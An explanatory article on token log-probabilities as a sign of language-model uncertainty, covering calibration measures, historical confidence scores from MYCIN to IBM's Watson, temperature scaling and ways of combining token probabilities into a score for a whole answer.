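# Token log-probabilities as a sign of language-model uncertainty, compared with the confidence scores of earlier systems

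## What a token log-probability is and what a confidence score should mean

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The log-probability, or logprob, of a token in the text is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Some companies give programmers logprobs on request, and many engineers treat them as a sign of how sure the model is. Used this way, a logprob is a kind of confidence score, which is a number that a system attaches to its output to help people decide how far to rely on it. Speech recognisers and medical expert systems had confidence scores long before there were chatbots based on large language models.

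Chatbot users normally see no confidence score. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a drug, the sentence has the same grammar and even tone as the right answer would, although the model computed a probability for every word of both. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. They prefer the one whose confidence follows its correctness, because its reader can tell which tenth of the answers to doubt. They also point out that users, and the software agents that act on a model's output, see only the generated text. Whether showing them the probabilities would help depends on what the probabilities measure and what makes a score worth showing.

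### One step of text generation

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model passes these tokens through its network, and the last layer outputs one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The tokeniser for the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 201,088 tokens, nearly all of which would make no sense after "is".

A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between logits matter: add ten to all of them and nothing changes. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it as

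pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature, normally 1. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

In an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens, the logits are 4, 3 and 1. At T = 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 77.4, gives the probabilities.

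| Token | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Logprob, T = 1 | Probability, T = 0.5 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.705 | −0.349 | 0.879 | 0.547 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.259 | −1.349 | 0.119 | 0.331 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.035 | −3.349 | 0.002 | 0.122 |

The software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step for the next token. At T = 1 it will write "Canberra" about seven times in ten and "Sydney" about one time in four. The two sentences read equally smoothly, and the difference in probability appears only in the recorded logprobs, −0.349 for "Canberra" and −1.349 for "Sydney".

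A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and lower probabilities have negative logprobs. Raising e to the power of the logprob gives the probability. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, does this for a task in which gpt-4o-mini classifies the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" as technology, politics, sports or art. The most likely first token was "Art", with a logprob of −0.028, or 97.23%. The next most likely was "Sports", at −4.278, or 1.39%.

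The probabilities of lower-ranked tokens are also informative. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier given a picture of a BMW. It may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than the probability it assigns "carrot", and those ratios show how the network has learned to group things. Similarly, a programmer who sees Sydney in second place learns more than they would from the 0.705 for Canberra alone.

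Temperature scales the gaps between logits. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely token, and one above 1 spreads probability more evenly, but the order of the tokens never changes. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, gives a range from 0 to 2. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the largest logit instead. According to the same page, developers can also add a bias from -100 to 100 to a chosen token's logit, which at the extremes is enough to ban the token or force it.

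"The probability the model gave" is an incomplete description. In the table, the same network and prompt give Canberra a probability of 0.547, 0.705 or 0.879, depending on the temperature. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for running models, returns logprobs from the model's raw output, before temperature and other adjustments. At T = 2 it would report −0.349 for Canberra, which corresponds to a probability of 0.705, although it had drawn the token with a probability of 0.547. Whoever runs the software can switch to the adjusted values. The raw values seem better for judging an answer because they don't depend on these adjustments.

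### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score from any source should have two properties. The first is calibration, which means that if the score is 0.7 for a large batch of answers, about 70% of them are right. The second is discrimination, which means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A score that gives every answer 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point with a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.) A second score gives 0.99 to fifty answers, of which 48 are right, and 0.90 to the other fifty, of which only 12 are right. This score is badly calibrated, because the answers it gives 0.90 are right only 24% of the time. But somebody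 with time to check only fifty answers could use it to find 38 of the 40 mistakes, by checking the fifty with the lower score. With the constant score, they would have to pick fifty at random and would find about 20.

Researchers quantify these properties with three measures. Each measure requires a confidence value for every answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

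ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The constant score has an ECE of 0. The overconfident one has gaps of 0.03 and 0.66 in two bins of equal size, so its ECE is 0.345.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet in which you draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win, which is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect ranking. The 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 such pairs. Under the overconfident score, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,824 pairs, the same confidence in 552 and the lower confidence in 24. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.875. Under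 the constant score every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

| | Every answer 0.60 | 0.99 or 0.90 | 0.99 and 0.90 changed to 0.96 and 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.345 | 0 |
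| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.110 |

The useless constant gets a lower, and so better, Brier score than the overconfident score, which finds nearly all the mistakes. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on training models to judge their own reasoning, notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, and the split shows why the constant does better. The uncertainty term is 0.24 for both scores because it depends only on how many answers were right. Resolution, which measures how well a score separates good answers from bad, lowers the overconfident score's Brier score by 0.1296, but poor calibration raises it by 0.2183.

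The last column of the table shows the effect of recalibrating the scores. If somebody marks the 100 answers and relabels 0.99 as 0.96 and 0.90 as 0.24, the calibration error falls to zero and the Brier score drops to 0.110. The AUROC doesn't change because, as Sarfati and colleagues point out, it depends only on the order of the scores, which this relabelling preserves. Relabelling can't make the constant score separate right answers from wrong ones, because that score is the same for every answer.

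This is a reason to care about discrimination more than some writers do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, since a score can rank answers well even when its numbers are meaningless. Their concern is reasonable for a reader who sees only "90%" and believes it, or for a program that accepts anything above 0.8 and would accept all 100 answers here. But a developer with a few hundred marked answers can often fix the numbers, at least as long as new questions resemble the marked ones, whereas a score that can't rank answers needs to be replaced.

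A low ECE proves little by itself because, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes, a perfectly calibrated model can still fail to separate right answers from wrong. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a score gives 0.36 to the fifty good answers and 0.84 to the fifty bad ones, its ECE with two bins is 0.60. With one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is harder to game because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by reporting the true probabilities.

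Calibration is easy to compute for multiple-choice questions, and for mathematics and code that a program can check. It is much harder to compute for essays, where "right" has no agreed meaning. Developers rarely publish even the easy figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them.

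### Missing knowledge and real chance

A score of 0.5 can mean that the model lacks a fact, or that there is no single fact to have.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information would remove it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. The date is definite, and checking his passport would remove the uncertainty.

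Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety in the outcome. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no extra context or training data will raise a prediction of heads above 50%. In language, the wording can vary too. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes a model that has the answer but still spreads its probability over several equally correct phrasings.

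Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different remedies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend looking things up or more training where knowledge is missing, and abstaining where the uncertainty is aleatoric. Abstaining is reasonable for a coin toss, but odd for a question with several good answers, since any of them would do. A logprob doesn't show which remedy applies, because a probability of one in six has a logprob of about −1.79 whether the token is a face of a die or a guess at somebody's birthday.

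Dice and coins are useful for testing models because their correct probabilities are known. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to roll a six-sided die, five times with the word "fair" in the prompt and five times without. It answered "4" all ten times. The average probability of that token was 0.96 without "fair" and 0.924 with it, compared with 0.167 for a real die. When they asked for a coin flip, "Heads" got a probability of almost 1. The 0.96 for "4" was a fairly good forecast of what GPT-4.1 would write, but a very poor estimate of how a die would land.

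### The next token and the truth

A token's log-probability (logprob) measures how likely the token is to come next, not how likely a statement is to be true. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) makes this distinction, noting that logprobs represent uncertainty over tokens, and so over ways of expressing a claim. Someone who thinks a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the word "vaccine". *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that reading logprobs as probabilities of events requires assuming, among other things, that what people say matches what is true.

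A token's probability sometimes seems to match the probability that the sentence is true, which makes the two easy to confuse. In UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Visualizing LLMs response uncertainty* (2024), GPT-4 continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.99995, which would also be a plausible probability that the sentence is true. When GPT-4 is asked to name the best food in one word, "pizza" gets 0.734. That can't be the probability that the answer is true, because there is no fact about which food is best. Both numbers came from the same softmax, and a reader can't tell from either number alone whether the answer is a matter of fact.

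In its recipe, OpenAI gave gpt-4o an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asked whether the text contained enough information to fully answer which concepts she had built with Charles Babbage. The article covers this only in part, but the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI says that such a figure measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct.

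Logprobs may still separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Statements that appear often in the training text tend to get a high probability, and such statements are more often true than not. But this is a correlation, and anyone relying on it has to measure its strength for each model and kind of question.

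## How earlier systems produced and displayed confidence

Computer programs have attached confidence scores to their conclusions since the 1970s, usually because a later step needed the number. A medical program used its scores to select which bacteria to treat for, a mail filter to choose a folder, and a quiz-show computer to decide whether to press the buzzer. Whether these systems were more open about uncertainty than chatbots are depends on who saw the scores, and a displayed score is useful only if it reflects how likely the conclusion is to be correct.

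### MYCIN's certainty factors

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules drawn from specialists. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much a finding should raise or lower belief in a hypothesis, such as the presence of a particular organism. According to *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, expert physicians estimated these numbers.

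Often several rules pointed to the same hypothesis, and MYCIN had to merge their factors. When both were positive, it used

CF = CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁ × CF₂

Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, works through a case in which two neighbours phone a man to tell him that his burglar alarm is ringing. One neighbour is a practical joker, so his call gets a certainty factor of only 0.5, while the more reliable neighbour's call gets 0.9. The second call adds nine tenths of the 0.5 that separates the first from certainty, so together they give 0.5 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.95. The rule that infers a burglary from the alarm has a factor of 0.99. MYCIN multiplied factors along a chain, so the factor for a burglary is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

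This looks like a 94% chance of a burglary, but it isn't one. A certainty factor measures a change in belief, and where the belief ends up depends on where it started. Heckerman showed that one can translate each factor into a likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For evidence in favour, the translation is

CF = (λ − 1) / λ

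A factor of 0.5 is then a ratio of 2, and 0.9 is a ratio of 10. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies ratios from independent evidence. The product is 20, which translates back to 0.95, exactly what MYCIN's formula gives. A ratio of 20 would raise the man's estimate of the chance that his alarm was ringing from 1 in 1,000 to about 2%, or from 50% to 95%, though the certainty factor is 0.95 in both cases.

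MYCIN's creators write in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they first turned to probability theory but gradually came to reject a purely probabilistic reading of their weights. They defended these certainty factors by showing that MYCIN performed as well as experts in the field. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) raised the more basic objection that the original definition of a certainty factor contradicted the formulas MYCIN used to combine them.

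A more practical problem was double counting. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl disaster. If each report has a factor of 0.5 (an invented figure), the three combine to 0.875, which is reasonable if the reporters are independent. If all three outlets had copied the same phone interview, the combined factor should stay near 0.5, but the formula would still give 0.875 because the rules don't record where the evidence came from. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Shortliffe, one of the two inventors of certainty factors, and Heckerman proposed replacing the factors with belief networks, which are diagrams of which facts depend on which, with probabilities attached.

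A doctor could ask MYCIN how it had reached a conclusion, and it would print the rules it had used with their certainty factors. But MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so the few people who used it were mostly researchers and the doctors who helped test it.

### Spam filters and other classifiers

A naive Bayes spam filter uses likelihood ratios directly. It learns from messages that people have marked as spam or genuine, and counts how often each word appears in each pile. For a new message, it starts from the overall odds of spam and multiplies by one ratio per word:

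odds of spam = prior odds × P(word₁ | spam) / P(word₁ | genuine) × P(word₂ | spam) / P(word₂ | genuine) × …

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1. A message contains one word that is ten times as common in spam as in genuine mail, another that is four times as common, and a colleague's name that is half as common. The odds that the message is spam are 1 × 10 × 4 × 0.5 = 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Unlike a certainty factor, this probability includes the prior odds.

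The method, which Heckerman calls "idiot Bayes", is "naive" because it treats words as independent once one knows whether the message is spam. If "wire" and "transfer" nearly always occur together, and each is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, they are effectively one piece of evidence with a ratio of 10, which from even odds gives a 91% probability of spam. The filter counts them twice and gets 100 to 1, or 99%. The Chernobyl example involves the same double counting. Long messages contain many related words, so naive Bayes probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1, and a filter with good discrimination can still be poorly calibrated.

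A spam filter compares its estimated probability that a message is spam with a threshold, which should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a genuine message is 99 times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter should remove a message only when the probability exceeds 99%. A badly calibrated filter can still work well, because its operator can adjust the threshold until few genuine messages are lost.

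Email users usually see which folder a message was put in, but not the estimated probability that it is spam. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, adds up points from many tests, including a Bayesian classifier, and writes the total into the message's header with the threshold for marking it as spam, which is 5 points by default. Mail programs normally hide these lines, so the score is mainly useful to administrators who want to know why a message was misclassified. Similarly, a bank's staff may see a fraud risk score for a card payment, while the customer only finds out that the payment failed.

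### Speech recognition and machine translation

Speech recognition is harder than spam filtering because the system must choose a whole sequence of words. Older recognisers tracked many possible transcripts and gave each a probability based on how well it matched the sound and how plausible it was as language. The confidence in a word was the total probability of the transcripts that had that word in that place.

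In an invented example, a caller to an airline leaves the recogniser with three candidates:

| Candidate transcript | Probability |
|---|---|
| flights to Austin today | 0.5 |
| flights to Boston today | 0.3 |
| flight to Austin today | 0.2 |

"Austin" gets 0.7 because it appears in candidates with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and "flights" gets 0.8. The best complete transcript has a probability of only 0.5, partly because of uncertainty between "flight" and "flights", which makes no difference to the booking. Scoring each word separately distinguishes this from the uncertainty about "Austin", which matters more. But "today" gets 1.0 only because the alternatives have been discarded. It would get the same score if the caller had said "Tuesday" and no surviving candidate contained that word.

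A telephone booking system could compare its confidence score for a city name with two thresholds. It accepted the city if the score was above the higher threshold, asked "Did you say Austin?" if the score was between the two, and asked the caller to repeat the name if the score was below the lower one. Callers could tell from the confirmation question that the system was unsure of the city, although they never heard a score such as 0.7.

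Many newer recognisers write a transcript one token at a time, much as a language model writes text, except that each token's probability also depends on the audio. Their confidence scores are therefore logprobs. OpenAI's transcription models gpt-4o-transcribe and gpt-4o-mini-transcribe return them to developers on request. By default, OpenAI's open-source recogniser, Whisper, transcribes a stretch of audio again at a higher temperature if the average logprob of its transcript falls below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. Amazon's transcription service instead gives each word a confidence value between 0 and 1.

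Logprobs are probably a better sign of correctness in a transcript than in a chatbot's answer. A transcript has to match what the speaker said, so there is usually only one right version, apart from differences in punctuation and spelling, whereas a chatbot can often word a good answer in several ways.

In the early 2000s, machine translation researchers borrowed a method from speech recognition and scored each translated word by the share of probability that went to candidate translations containing it. With this method, a correct word can score low when another word would also be correct. If half the probability goes to "car" and half to "automobile", each word gets 0.5. The score measures agreement among the system's candidates, but a translator wants to know whether the word is acceptable.

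Quality estimation trains a separate model to judge machine translations. People mark each word of many translations as good or bad, or correct the translations while software counts their edits. The model learns to predict these labels or edit counts from the original sentence and the machine translation, without a human translation to compare against. It can give "car" and "automobile" equally high scores when either is correct. It doesn't need the translation system's probabilities, so it also works with systems that return only text. However, it requires human labelling, and a model trained on news articles may do badly on medical leaflets.

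Translation companies use these scores to decide which sentences a person should check. They may publish a sentence with few predicted edits as it is, and have a translator redo one with many from scratch. Readers of the finished leaflet see neither the scores nor which sentences a person checked.

### IBM's Watson

IBM built Watson, a question-answering computer, to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where it beat two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, in February 2011. A wrong answer on the show loses as much money as a right answer earns, so a player who buzzes at every clue will lose a lot.

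*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system went from a clue to a confidence score. Watson searched its stored texts and databases and produced several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter kept roughly 100 for closer study, and more than 50 programs then scored the evidence for each in very different ways. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counted matching words gave Ford nearly as high a score as Nixon, but one that compared grammatical structure favoured Nixon because he received the pardon. For a clue about a tax collector in 1594, a program that checked dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

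Watson next merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", so that they wouldn't compete. To turn dozens of scores into one number, IBM ran the system on old clues with known answers and trained a model to predict which candidates were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* describes this as several stages of logistic regression. One stage gives each score x a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

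confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

IBM fitted these weights to whether an answer was right, whereas a token's probability comes from training to predict text.

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the value of accurate confidence scores with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of clues right if they answered them all. A system with perfect confidence scores can answer only the half of the clues with the highest scores and get 80% of them right. If the scores are meaningless, the system will get 40% right however few clues it answers. By 2010, Watson was getting about 85% of its answers right when it answered 70% of clues.

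Watson buzzed when its confidence exceeded a threshold, normally close to 50%. For a clue worth D dollars and a confidence of c, the expected gain from answering is cD − (1 − c)D, or (2c − 1)D, which is positive when c is above one half. In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) report simulations in which a somewhat lower threshold worked better early in the game, since staying silent gives the other players a chance to score. But Watson was slightly overconfident around 50%, and its wrong answers often helped its opponents find the right one, so they think 50% may have been prudent. Near the end of a game, Watson sometimes stayed silent however confident it was, because it was guaranteed to win as long as it didn't lose money.

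An on-screen panel showed television viewers Watson's top three answers, its confidence in each, and the current threshold for buzzing, according to an IBM blog post. Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, liked the panel because it gave "some insight into the range of things it was considering". Sometimes it showed a right answer that Watson had not chosen. For example, IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* describes a clue that asked for a period of art. Watson answered with an artist, although the correct period was on its list with a low probability.

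Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game, in the episode of 15 February 2011. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. The correct answer was Chicago. Contestants must answer in Final Jeopardy, so Watson responded "What is Toronto?????" IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* explains the five question marks as a sign of very low confidence.

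David Ferrucci, who led the project, reported Watson's confidence two weeks later in PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011) as 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. He wrote that Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue at that confidence. Watson had learned that category titles are a weak guide to the answer, so it didn't rule out a Canadian city. When the team added the words "This U.S. City" to the clue, Chicago ranked first.

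A press report, *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011), gives a different confidence, about 30%, and connects it with Watson's small bet of $947. Ferrucci's figures seem the better guide to Watson's confidence in its answer, since he gives one for each city. The 30% may be a separate estimate. Players bet in this round before they see the clue, and Tesauro (2011), in *Watson's wagering strategies*, explains that Watson predicted its chances from the category title alone. This would reconcile the two accounts, but it is a guess.

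Either number was far more useful than the answer "Toronto" alone. The answer was clearly wrong, but the scores of 14% and 11% showed that Watson had low confidence in both of its top candidates and rated them almost equally. A low score didn't always mean a wrong answer. Rashid reports that Watson had 32% confidence in its answer to a clue about a museum theft, introduced it as a guess, and was right.

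IBM worried about how such mistakes would look. Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the project, told Roell in *The best books on Watson* that a group known as the "dumb team" tried to keep Watson from giving embarrassing answers. IBM considered having Watson say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

### Were the older systems more open?

| System | What received a score | What the score decided | Who normally saw it |
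|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Each possible organism | Which organisms to treat for | Doctors and researchers who tried it |
| Spam filter | Each message | Inbox or junk folder | Administrators |
| Telephone speech recogniser | Each word | Accept, confirm or ask again | Developers |
| Translation quality estimation | Each word or sentence | Whether a person checks it | Translators and their managers |
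| Watson on television | Each candidate answer | Whether to buzz | Everyone watching |

Only Watson's confidence scores were shown to a large audience, in a televised exhibition where they added to the drama. Specialists and operators were the only people who saw the other systems' scores. For ordinary users, then, older systems were mostly no more open about their confidence than language models are.

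In all five systems, the designers had built a score for what mattered, such as the message or the answer, and the system acted on that score. A caller who heard "Did you say Austin?" didn't need to see the number, because the system had already used it. A chatbot's token probabilities usually affect only the choice of the next token.

The older systems had an easier task, though. A spam filter has two possible answers, so a probability of 0.95 for spam leaves 0.05 for not spam. It makes one decision per message, which is either right or wrong. People mark messages as junk every day, which gives it plenty of labelled data. Watson had no fixed list of answers, but each clue had one accepted answer, and IBM could train on about 25,000 old clues and their answers. A chatbot's reply to a question about a tenant's rights may contain twenty claims, some right and some wrong, and nobody has marked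 thousands of similar replies claim by claim.

Much of this advantage returns when a developer limits a language model's task to a fixed set of answers. Examples include the headline classifier in the previous section and OpenAI's Decisions API, a service for such questions that launched in October 2026.

### Overconfident classifiers and how to repair them

A classifier's probabilities can be badly wrong even when the possible answers are fixed and there are plenty of labelled examples. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested neural networks that sort images and documents into fixed classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a newer design. The ResNet got more pictures right, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration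 error (ECE) was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet.

Guo and colleagues suggest that large networks become overconfident because of how they are trained. Training minimises a penalty called the negative log-likelihood, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by making the network more confident. Raising the probability of a correct class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, although the classification was already right. This extra confidence carries over to new pictures, where the network makes more mistakes. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the log-likelihood on the same pictures got worse. Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks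 had larger calibration errors, but they don't claim to have proved what causes the problem.

The difference in calibration between old and new networks depends on the dataset. It was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with only ten classes, where LeNet's calibration error was 3.02% and the 110-layer ResNet's was 4.6%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated. The 2017 results therefore show that softmax scores can be poorly calibrated even when a classifier is usually right, but not that larger or more accurate networks must be overconfident.

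The repairs are simple. For a classifier with two classes, Platt scaling takes the raw output z and computes a new probability

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Developers choose a and b to fit labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, an output of 4 becomes 88% instead of the usual 98%. The formula has the same form as Watson's final step, but uses one score instead of many.

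Temperature scaling extends this to any number of classes and fits only one number, T, which divides every logit before the softmax. T is the temperature from the Canberra example, but here it changes only the classifier's reported confidence, not the class it picks. If answers with a reported confidence of about 70% are correct only 55% of the time, the Canberra figures suggest that a T near 2 may be about right.

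Guo and colleagues compared this with several other methods, including matrix scaling, which can adjust each class's logit using all the others. Some of the calibration errors they measured were as follows.

| Dataset and network | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet (110 layers) | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% | 13.24% |
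| 20 News, averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 9.10% |
| Reuters, averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's calibration error by more than nine tenths, and finding the right temperature took a fraction of a second. Matrix scaling increased the error because it overfit: with 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and there were only 5,000 images to fit them on. The Reuters news classifier was already well calibrated, and most of the methods made its calibration slightly worse.

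*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) calls temperature scaling "popular and widely adopted". It can change which inputs look most certain, but only when there are more than two classes. Suppose one picture has a single serious rival class, one logit behind the leading class, while another has 99 rivals, each six logits behind. At temperature T = 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.80. At T = 2, they are 0.62 and 0.17, so the order reverses.

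Both repairs also depend on future inputs resembling the labelled examples. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites earlier work that found that accuracy and calibration both get worse when the data change. Spam filters' data change constantly because spammers reword their messages to get past them, but each click on the junk button gives the filter a new label to learn from.

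## Turning token probabilities into a score for an answer

An image classifier assigns one label to each picture, so its top probability can serve as the score for the whole result. A language model chooses one token at a time, so a ten-token sentence has ten probabilities. A single score for the sentence requires combining them, and the same sentence can look reliable or doubtful depending on how they are combined.

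The invented sentence "The old bridge opened to the public in 1932." has ten tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. The model gave the date a probability of only 0.20 and each of the other nine tokens 0.98.

| Rule | Formula | Result for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logprobs | Σ log pₜ | −1.79, a probability of 0.17 |
| Mean logprob | (1/n) Σ log pₜ | −0.18, a geometric mean of 0.84 |
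| Perplexity | exp(−mean logprob) | 1.20 |
| Minimum | smallest pₜ | 0.20 |

In the formulas, pₜ is the probability of the token at position t, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a newspaper prints any sentence that scores above 0.5 and has a person check the rest. It would print the date unchecked if it used the mean, but a person would check the date if it used the sum or the minimum.

### Sums, means and the length of the answer

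Adding logprobs is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the sum is the log of the probability that the model would write exactly this text. Extra tokens can only lower that probability. A hundred-token answer has a probability of only 0.13 even if every token in it has a probability of 0.98. This is lower than the probability of the bridge sentence.

OpenAI's recipe includes the logprobs for a real answer from gpt-4o-mini. Asked to say in a short sentence whether artificial intelligence had grown in the last decade, the model wrote 21 tokens beginning with "Yes". It gave "Yes" a probability of almost 100%, but the whole sentence about 4%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the choice of wording, such as "grown" at 0.48 and "advancing" at 0.52.

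Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes this automatic penalty. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two measures always rank answers in the same order. With both, adding high-probability tokens dilutes the effect of an improbable one. If the bridge sentence went on for another twenty tokens at 0.98, its geometric mean would rise from 0.84 to 0.93, though the date would be just as doubtful.

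Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured both effects by fitting straight lines to 2,000 outputs per dataset from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When it translated German into English, uncertainty based on the sum rose with length, with a slope of 0.445. Perplexity had a slope of −0.076, so longer translations looked slightly safer. The quality of the translations barely changed with length. Their remedy is to predict each answer's uncertainty from its length and keep only the difference:

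corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − (a × length + b)

They judged the result by the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves as one discards the most uncertain outputs. Random discarding scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1. For translation, the correction raised the sum's ratio by 0.09 to 0.18, depending on how they measured quality, and perplexity's by 0.02 to 0.05.

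Length is sometimes informative, though. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, longer solutions were more often wrong, presumably because harder problems take more steps. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues put back the part of the length trend that reflects quality. This improved results by 0.09 for perplexity but not for the sum, which suggests that the sum's penalty on long solutions was already about right.

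A larger comparison gives no clear reason to prefer the mean. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) ran two open models on question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. They grouped the outputs by length and computed the prediction-rejection ratio for each group.

| Output length in characters | Sum of logprobs | Perplexity | Mean token entropy |
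|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The plain sum did at least as well as perplexity in six of the seven groups. All three scores were much weaker on long outputs, where a method that compares several sampled answers still reached 0.63. The rows differ in task as well as length, since one-character outputs are mostly letters in multiple-choice tests and the long ones include worked solutions and summaries.

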